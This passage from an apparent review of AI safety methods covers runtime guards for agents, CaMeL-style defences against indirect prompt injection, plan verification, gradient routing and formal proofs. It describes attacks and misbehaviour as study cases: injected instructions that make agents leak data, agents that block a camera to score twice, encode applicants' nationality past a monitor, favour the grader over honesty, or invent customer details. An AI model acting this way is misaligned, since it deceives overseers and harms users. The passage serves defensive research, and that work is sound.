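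| AgentSpec | Agents that write and run code | Over 90% of unsafe runs prevented | – | Milliseconds per rule |
| Agent-C, with GPT-5 | Customer service | Compliance with rules rose from 83.7% to 100% | Rose from 66.1% to 70.6% | Not reported |

ProbGuard learns a probabilistic model of an agent from recorded runs and intervenes when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. Agent-C improved task success because it makes the model generate a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one. Of six such systems, only AgentSpec had its overhead reported in milliseconds, and no study in the review measured how much longer a whole task took. The computing overhead of constraining agents at run time is therefore largely unknown, at least in this literature.

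### Keeping instructions and data apart

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and files. An attacker can hide instructions in any of these, and the agent may follow them. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system whose design limits what such instructions can do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Monday's meeting notes and send Julie a summary.

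1. A *privileged* model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the file, has it summarised and emails the result to Julie.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, for example that the notes may go only to people who already have access to them.

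An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends an email, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes. This is a guarantee in the sense used earlier because it holds for anything an attacker might write. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that the interpreter tracks every value correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's first prompt as a gap, along with manipulated outputs and side channels.

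The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 949 combinations of a task with an attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that an unprotected GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks without attacks, and that 57.7% of attacks succeeded. They cite published results for CaMeL in which the same model completed 53.6% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without protection. The drop of 29 percentage points in tasks completed is approximate because the two figures come from different teams, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results.

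Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried a second language model that strips suspicious instructions from whatever the tools return. This filter also stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and the agent still completed 74.1% of the tasks. The filter has the better scores, but unlike CaMeL it offers no guarantee against new attacks, and the researchers themselves conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

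### What the separation costs

CaMeL loses capability because it plans before seeing any data and because its policies restrict where data may go.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much CaMeL's planning alone reduces task success by running it with no policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks that several agents solve together. Success fell by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the need for a step became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. An ordinary agent can add the step, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already written into its program. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued anyway.

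Policies can reduce task completion even more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. Some of the tasks conflict with the policies. For example, an agent can't both pay a bill according to instructions in a file and refuse to let untrusted files influence payments.

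Their own system lets the program *endorse* untrusted data by declaring, at a visible point, that the data may be treated as trusted. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file, so no rule about where data comes from could distinguish the attack from the task.

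Garby and colleagues also found a leak in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true. If the customer's balance is high, it sets *tmp* to false. Then, if *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false. At the end, *rich* is true exactly when the balance is high, so it reveals a secret. But when the balance is high, the program never runs the instruction that changes *rich*, so CaMeL doesn't label *rich* secret and would let the program send its value in an email. Garby and colleagues' own interpreter comes with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that it prevents such leaks. Developers still have to label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

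The separation is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo, and a single run used about half of the plan. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance, though some small open models improved by up to 19%.

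An attacker cannot add actions to such a plan, but can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. As with the grid robot, the rules worked as designed, but the agent misperceived its environment.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

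Giving each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect the team. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent that asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to Julie. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The fetching agent and the coordinator treated the instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the sending agent, which treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as a trusted request and emailed the details to the outside address.

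The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message one channel for instructions and another for data, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra restriction lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models. These results are a practical case of Spera's theorem that safe components can form an unsafe system, and show that checking the connections between components can be done with little loss of task success.

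Results varied widely around this average. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had only drawbacks for GPT-5.5 on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapted to their targets broke every frontier model included in a large public competition.

### Rules about whole plans

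CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so it can't easily enforce a rule about something that must happen later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a diagram of states and transitions, and a model checker searches every path for a violation. If the checker finds one, it returns the path that contains it, and the privileged model tries to repair the program before any tool has run, so no actions need to be undone.

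Their example is an agent that responds to security alerts. In the rules below, A means "on every path the plan could take".

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Get approval before cutting a computer off from the network | AG(isolate → already approved) |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket that the agent opens | AG(open ticket → AF(resolve or escalate)) |
| Cut the computer off at some point | AF(isolate) |

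A plan can break the second rule by omitting a required step, even if every step it contains is harmless. Rules of the form "never do X" also can't ensure that a plan is useful, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. An attacker could exploit this by persuading the agent to ignore an alert, which the third rule is meant to catch.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the comparison illustrates a difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often it matters. CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL, because it reproduced only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a file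 at that moment. Both systems also blocked 17 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when there was no attack.

The third rule is right for this scenario but would be wrong for a false alarm, when the agent should leave the computer connected. More generally, checking whole plans makes it more important to get the specification right, and people who write rules in English need a person or a tool to translate them.

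### Translating rules into logic

A translation can be grammatical and still have the wrong meaning. Suppose a model turns "isolate a computer only after approval" into AG(isolate → AF approve). This formula requires approval at the time of isolation or later, so a model checker that works correctly would still accept a plan that isolates the computer first and gets approval afterwards.

Dantas and colleagues consider translation into formal language the main bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into the formal language PDDL. GPT-4o's translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. These results come from one benchmark, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models. CaMeLoT avoids some of the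 risk by having the language model fill in one of ten fixed patterns, such as "B only after A", which ordinary code then turns into a formula. The model can still choose the wrong pattern.

In their review, Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, Very Low, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They rate the other two Moderate. These ratings may be too high, because they started every claim at High, while the guidelines they adapted start observational studies at Low. When they repeated their search in September, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

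### The verifier tax

One of the claims rated Very Low has become well known. According to the review, one study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly, because agents found other unsafe routes. The review calls this the *verifier tax* and describes it as a drop in the rate of safe success caused by enforcement, but the study supports a different conclusion.

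*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, where an agent handles simulated customers' requests under written rules. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times under each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in all. In the first design, the model simply acted. In the second, it planned, proposed actions and then checked them for general mistakes. The third and strictest design also gave the checking step the company's rules.

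The "verifier" was the same language model with a different prompt, and it offered no guarantee. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. A separate program searched the records for violations, and a run counted as a *safe success* only if it reached the right result without violating a rule.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, strictest design | Safe success, strictest design | Tokens, relative to no verifier |
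|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Safe success was as rare or rarer without the verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low rate. The verifier also hardly changed overall success, except for a fall of about 3 points for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks. The drawback the study did measure was extra computing, as runs with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

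The agents' most common violation was making up customers' details. For GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of the retail runs contained a violation of this kind. In one run, a customer didn't want to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. This agent had no verifier, so it wasn't trying to get around a blocked action.

The 94% figure (more exactly, 94.1%) is the share of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals that the verifier caught on the retail tasks only. Even if that rate is accurate, an agent that made ten forbidden proposals would get at least one past the verifier 46% of the time. But Sah and colleagues also report only three safety rejections for that model on those tasks, which is hard to reconcile with either the 94.1% or the number of violations. The verifier and the program that searched the records probably counted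 different things.

An exact check would suit this failure better than a language model's opinion. Sah and colleagues propose that the system reject any customer or order number that no tool has returned earlier in the conversation, which takes a few lines of code. They haven't tested this, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small programs of this type, which compare a proposed action with the database before it runs, raised both safety and task success. Blocking forbidden actions helped with task success because some of them would have damaged the records and made the task impossible to finish.

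Rules that aren't written for a particular task do worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 71.8% of one set of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. If one run in a thousand were an attack, those rates would mean about 400 false alarms for every attack caught.

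## Training experiments: blocking causal paths

A rule that blocks a forbidden action doesn't change a network's tendency to attempt it, and agents sometimes find a route the rule doesn't cover. Researchers have therefore tried to keep training from producing bad tendencies by cutting one of the paths through which it shapes a network. They have blocked the paths from later rewards to earlier choices, from dangerous text to most of the weights, and from unwanted internal concepts to what the network learns. These methods provide measured reductions, not proofs, so each figure below holds only for the models, tasks and attacks in that experiment.

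### Rewards that arrive later

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would object to. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take at least two steps, where no single step would earn the extra reward. One of its tests, Camera Dropbox, puts an agent on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice.

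Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves and the trick takes 15. The intended route then earns 0.95 and the trick 1.85. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, so the first push towards the camera gets credit for both boxes. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward r and an overseer's approval A:

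> ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T
>
> MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The push towards the camera now earns −0.01 plus its approval, which will be small if the overseer sees no good reason to block a camera. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

MONA blocks every path that runs from an action through later states and rewards back into training, while a path-specific objective blocks only the paths through chosen variables. Farquhar and colleagues prove from the influence diagram that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. The proof covers only the training objective, so the trained network might still carry out multi-step reward hacks for other reasons, for example because it learned to do so in earlier training.

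| Test | Multi-step hack | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: the agent writes tests, then a program that must pass them | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
| Loans: the agent summarises an application, then decides from the summary | Encode the applicant's nationality in the summary | Very high score, decisions depend on nationality | About the best score possible without nationality |
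| Camera Dropbox | Block the camera and score twice | 91.5% hacking | 0.0% hacking |

The coding and loan agents were versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the loan test, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary training taught the agent to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant, the agent called the requested loan small relative to her income. For an English applicant with identical finances, it added that the loan was still significant because her disposable income was so low. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

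Farquhar and colleagues built the loan data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. MONA therefore lost as much as 30 percentage points of accuracy. In Camera Dropbox, it lost the reward for one of the two boxes. But all of the lost reward came from behaviour the designers didn't want, so these tests don't show how much MONA would lose on a task with a good reward.

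MONA could keep an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' first impression would have withheld approval, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned the move. Overseeing every step also takes more work. An agent that takes 200 steps per task needs 200 judgements, while ordinary training can use a single score at the end. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

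### Where the approval comes from

In MONA, the overseer's approval has to depend on how good a step looks in advance, not on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tried automating the overseer on the loan test by letting a frozen model finish the task from the current step and using its score as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account, and the hacking came back. Consequence-invariant training follows a similar principle, but MONA is looser because it still rewards immediate results.

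In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval of the original test with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work, so too little training probably explains the failure. The lack of hacking is also less impressive as a result, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has had little chance to learn the harder trick. Heath confirmed the original hacking rates of 91.5% and 0.0% from the released data, without retraining the original neural networks.

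MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to win approval for the current step. It can't stop a chatbot from flattering a user in a single reply, or a coding agent from writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

### Learning to please the grader

The remaining incentive matters more if reinforcement learning tends to produce models that seek the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found evidence of this in OpenAI's o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). Ordinary tests can't detect the tendency, because a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards good work.

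The researchers therefore varied what they taught the model about its grader. They took checkpoints, saved versions of the model from different points in training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

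| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. Deliberately teaching reward hacking to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

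The o3 checkpoints all came from one training run, which left out safety training, and the trend was much clearer in some evaluations than in others. Højmark and colleagues didn't test MONA, but their result suggests a weakness in it, because all of a MONA agent's foresight comes from the approval signal. If training produces an agent that seeks approval for its own sake, only the overseer's judgement can stop it from carrying out a bad plan that looks good.

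### Weights that developers can delete

Developers may also want a model to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The usual method is *data filtering*, which removes the relevant text before training, but filters are imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a biology filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it removes is hazardous, and it discards over 8% of the training data.

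*Gradient routing*, a method from 2024, keeps all the text but controls which weights it can change. Shilov and colleagues' version, *selective gradient masking*, reserves a small group of weights in every layer, θ_F, for the knowledge that developers want to remove. The remaining weights are θ_R. With L as the loss and η as the step size, training follows these rules:

| Label on the text | Change to θ_F | Change to θ_R |
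|---|---|---|
| Remove | −η ∂L/∂θ_F | None |
| Keep | None (θ_F is zero while the network processes this text) | −η ∂L/∂θ_R |
| No label | −η ∂L/∂θ_F | −η ∂L/∂θ_R |

After training, the developers set θ_F to zero. The method thus blocks the path from text labelled "remove" to the remaining weights. The rule for "keep" text trains the network to work without θ_F.

Dangerous text without a label can still change θ_R, but once θ_F has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes θ_F, an effect known as *absorption*. Shilov and colleagues measured it by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted θ_F, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7%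 of the unlabelled amount. With data filtering, by contrast, the model keeps the full effect of any text the filter misses.

A more realistic test used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia with Wikipedia's own topic labels. The test compared this method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Learning general knowledge took 5–6% more compute than in ordinary training.

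Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their model predicted text, because a model with 254 million weights is too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities. Like filtering, the method can't stop a user from pasting the missing knowledge into the prompt.

### One model with several removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. A vaccine laboratory could then use a model with the virology module switched on, while the public used the same model with that module switched off.

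GRAM, with 800 million weights and four modules (for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), did about as well as data filtering. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so producing five versions took five times as much computing as GRAM, which needed about as much as one ordinary model. GRAM's four modules can be switched on in any of 16 combinations. When every document had a label, GRAM removed knowledge no better than LoRA, a method that needs less computing and adds small sets of weights after the main training. GRAM's advantage appeared when the labels were incomplete.

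Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by finding the point in ordinary training at which a normal model reaches the same loss. With labels on only half the data, GRAM's score on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Zero would mean complete removal, but 0.60 isn't necessarily a failure, because much of a model's skill at predicting a virology paper is general skill with English and scientific prose, which a model without virology should keep.

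With both GRAM and data filtering, the removal became more thorough as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The evidence is weakest at the top of that range, where the researchers trained each model only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep did not fit the trend, and the researchers plotted their guess at the correct value. Even the largest model tested was only about a two-hundredth of the size of Kimi K2. Nobody has shown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on GRAM, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any production model.

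### How long removal lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a developer who releases them needs to know how quickly someone could restore what was removed. Older methods, called *unlearning*, try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), these methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on an even mix of biology and other text until the models matched the ordinary model's performance on biology.

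| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak data filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict data filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

An attacker would need about two thirds as much text as the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data, which amounts to teaching the model the subject again. Masking resisted retraining seven times as long as RMU did, but no longer than strict filtering. Roland and colleagues likewise found GRAM about as resistant as filtering when they retrained on roughly half a million tokens per subject. They expect an attacker with much more text to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

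Some researchers have tried to make retraining slow. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences on language models and found that all ten failed under ordinary fine-tuning once they varied the training settings. A model with filtered training data generally resisted retraining longest. Their own method changes the weights so that the model gives the same answers but breaks under standard fine-tuning. It worked against several training algorithms, with little effect on ordinary performance.

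They then proved that it can't stop a skilled attacker. For a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including their own, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the original speed by enlarging the model, and the resources needed grow only in proportion to the increase in size. Such defences may still prevent accidental misuse. Filtering and gradient routing rely on the model lacking certain knowledge rather than on slow training, so their protection lasts until someone supplies that knowledge.

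### Routing a bad habit

Gradient routing can also isolate a behaviour. In 2024, researchers tested it in reinforcement learning only with a network of 273,000 weights on a five-by-five grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion weights. Its method, GRAFT, adds two groups of new weights to a finished model, and the researchers delete one group after training. When a monitor flags a run as reward hacking, GRAFT uses that run to update only the group that will be deleted. All other runs update both groups.

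The usual alternative is to subtract reward whenever the monitor flags something, but that also rewards the model for avoiding detection. GRAFT blocks this path because the monitor's output never affects the reward, only which weights the run can update.

In the main experiment, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned both a solution and a program to test it. It could cheat by returning a test that always passed, by deleting the rule against using a number twice, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor recognised only the always-passing test. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using that trick and deleted the rule in about 26% of runs instead, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem solved. With GRAFT, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of runs while the disposable weights were in place, but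 cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted them. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training, roughly the same as with the best alternative.

GRAFT probably stopped the undetected tricks here because the full model already earned its reward with the detectable one and had little to gain from trying others. That doesn't explain some smaller tests, where undetected hacking continued throughout training, yet deleting the weights still removed most of it.

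Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the resulting model cheated on none of 99 test tasks. The untrained model cheated on about 30%, and so did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. By the earlier rule of thumb, zero out of 99 suggests a true rate below about 3%. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods kept hacking under about 5%, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

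In six small test environments, models trained with GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than models trained with a reward penalty. This can happen because useful skills end up in the disposable weights, or because the model hacks so consistently that it never practises the intended task. The researchers chose environments in which penalties backfire, so they didn't measure how common that problem is.

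### Concepts that training may not use

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers named *emergent misalignment*.

Some proposed remedies act on a network's *activations*, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer. A character trait often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find this direction, called a *persona vector*. It is the average of the activations over answers that show the trait, minus the average over answers that don't.

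*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a method from 2025, deletes an unwanted direction while the network trains. If v is the direction, with length 1, the method replaces the activations a with

> a − (a · v)v.

For example, if v is (1, 0), then (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Earlier layers can no longer affect the answer through v, so gradient descent gets no signal to strengthen what they do along v. The developers remove the block after training.

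*Preventative steering* instead adds the unwanted direction during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires a total push of 3 towards malice. If the weights supply w and the trainers add s, the loss might be (w + s − 3)². Without steering, training ends with w = 3, and the finished model is malicious. With s = 3, the model already fits the data, so w stays at 0. With s = 2, training still raises w to 1, so the strength of the steering matters.

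In a real network, both methods block only one direction, so the network may still fit the data through a related concept that nobody has identified, like the mobile game in Armstrong and Gorman's example. The methods take little computation, but somebody has to find the right concept before training starts.

Steering has had only modest success in independent tests. In Ward and colleagues' number task, it reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five defences, including steering with an "evil" persona vector. They tested whether each prevented broad misalignment while still letting the model learn its task and write coherently. The best defence overall mixed in ordinary training examples, chosen by how differently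 an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them, and used no internal concepts.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) is similar to concept ablation but more selective. It splits the activations into many features and finds the ones that cause misalignment by checking that they can both produce and repair it. During fine-tuning, it penalises the model for moving those features from their original values in the harmful direction. *BLOCK-EM* also describes a limit of this approach when fine-tuning on the narrow task goes on for a long time.

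Deleting the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to give bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Deleting the model's own misalignment direction after training cut the rate to 1.30%. Deleting a direction found in another copy of the same base model, which had learned to write insecure code, raised it to 15.28%. Developers therefore can't assume that deleting a direction found in one training run will reduce misalignment in another.

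*Conditional misalignment* examined common remedies for misalignment, including further training on harmless data and training prompts that present the bad behaviour as permitted. Models treated this way could pass standard tests, then misbehave as broadly as before when a question contained cues from the original training data. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss this, so a low measured rate of misalignment can mislead.

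## Systems in use: verified software and the price of a proof

None of the training methods above gives a proof about the finished network, but engineers can prove properties of the ordinary code that runs it. For decades such proofs were rare because each took experts years to write. AI has greatly reduced that effort, and much of the remaining human work is making sure that a proof proves the right property.

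### How a program gets a proof

A verified program has three parts: an implementation (the code), a specification, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Suppose a bank's program moves x pounds from an account holding a pounds to one holding b pounds:

> transfer(a, b, x) = (a − x, b + x) if 0 ≤ x ≤ a, and (a, b) otherwise.

The specification is that no transfer may leave a negative balance:

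> For all whole numbers a, b and x, if a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then both results of transfer(a, b, x) are at least 0.

The proof covers infinitely many transfers with two cases. If 0 ≤ x ≤ a, then a − x ≥ 0 because x is at most a, and b + x ≥ 0 because neither b nor x is negative. Otherwise the balances don't change.

If the programmer had checked only that x ≤ a, a customer could "transfer" −50 pounds to somebody with 20 pounds, which would take 50 pounds from that person and leave a balance of −30. Tests with ordinary amounts would miss the bug, but the proof would fail because nothing would guarantee that b + x ≥ 0.

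In a *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write all three parts in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of the proof. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explains that users have to trust only the kernel. They can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have themselves been verified. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

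In the languages Dafny and Verus, by contrast, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. This usually takes less work, but Verus outputs no proof that a second program could check (*SaltBench*, Hickey, 2026), so users have to trust the whole tool.

Trust in verification tools is sometimes misplaced. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on LessWrong, describes using an AI model with hacking skills to find confirmed soundness bugs, which let false statements pass, in Verus, Rocq and other popular tools. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may stumble on one.

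### The record before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its verification in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took about two person-years to write. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Proving the kernel correct took at least five times as much labour as writing it.

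*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that even this proof covers only a version that runs on a single processor core, makes assumptions about how the hardware translates memory addresses, and excludes devices that write directly to memory.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether such proofs help against real attackers. Its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, put seL4 and other verified components into a small quadcopter and into Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2016 that professional hackers had found the original helicopter easy to take over. Given six weeks and access to one part of the rebuilt helicopter's computer system, they still couldn't reach the flight controls.

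The engineers relied on seL4's isolation proofs rather than verifying all the helicopter's software. The proofs show that untrusted components can't interfere with critical ones, so an attacker who took over an untrusted component gained nothing else. This is good evidence for the approach, though it comes from one team's failed attack. The engineers had also redesigned the system around the kernel, so we can't tell from the test how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

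### What AI can prove

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the effort of writing proofs by hand. It also reports that general coding agents, given a whole lemma to prove, do better than systems built specifically for proofs.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for measuring progress. In *vericoding*, an AI receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. The share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it deals with the number formats that computers actually use. In the bank example, adding 200 million to a balance of 2 billion overflows a 32-bit number and can give −2,094,967,296, so the proof above would fail.

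The Lean figure is now badly out of date. For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under nearly the original procedure, with five attempts and no tools, hardly more than GPT-5 had in 2025. When Yao let it reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. Ten calls cost about 15 cents per task at list prices, assuming no charge for reusing earlier text. The procedure was evidently a large part of the reason for the low score in 2025.

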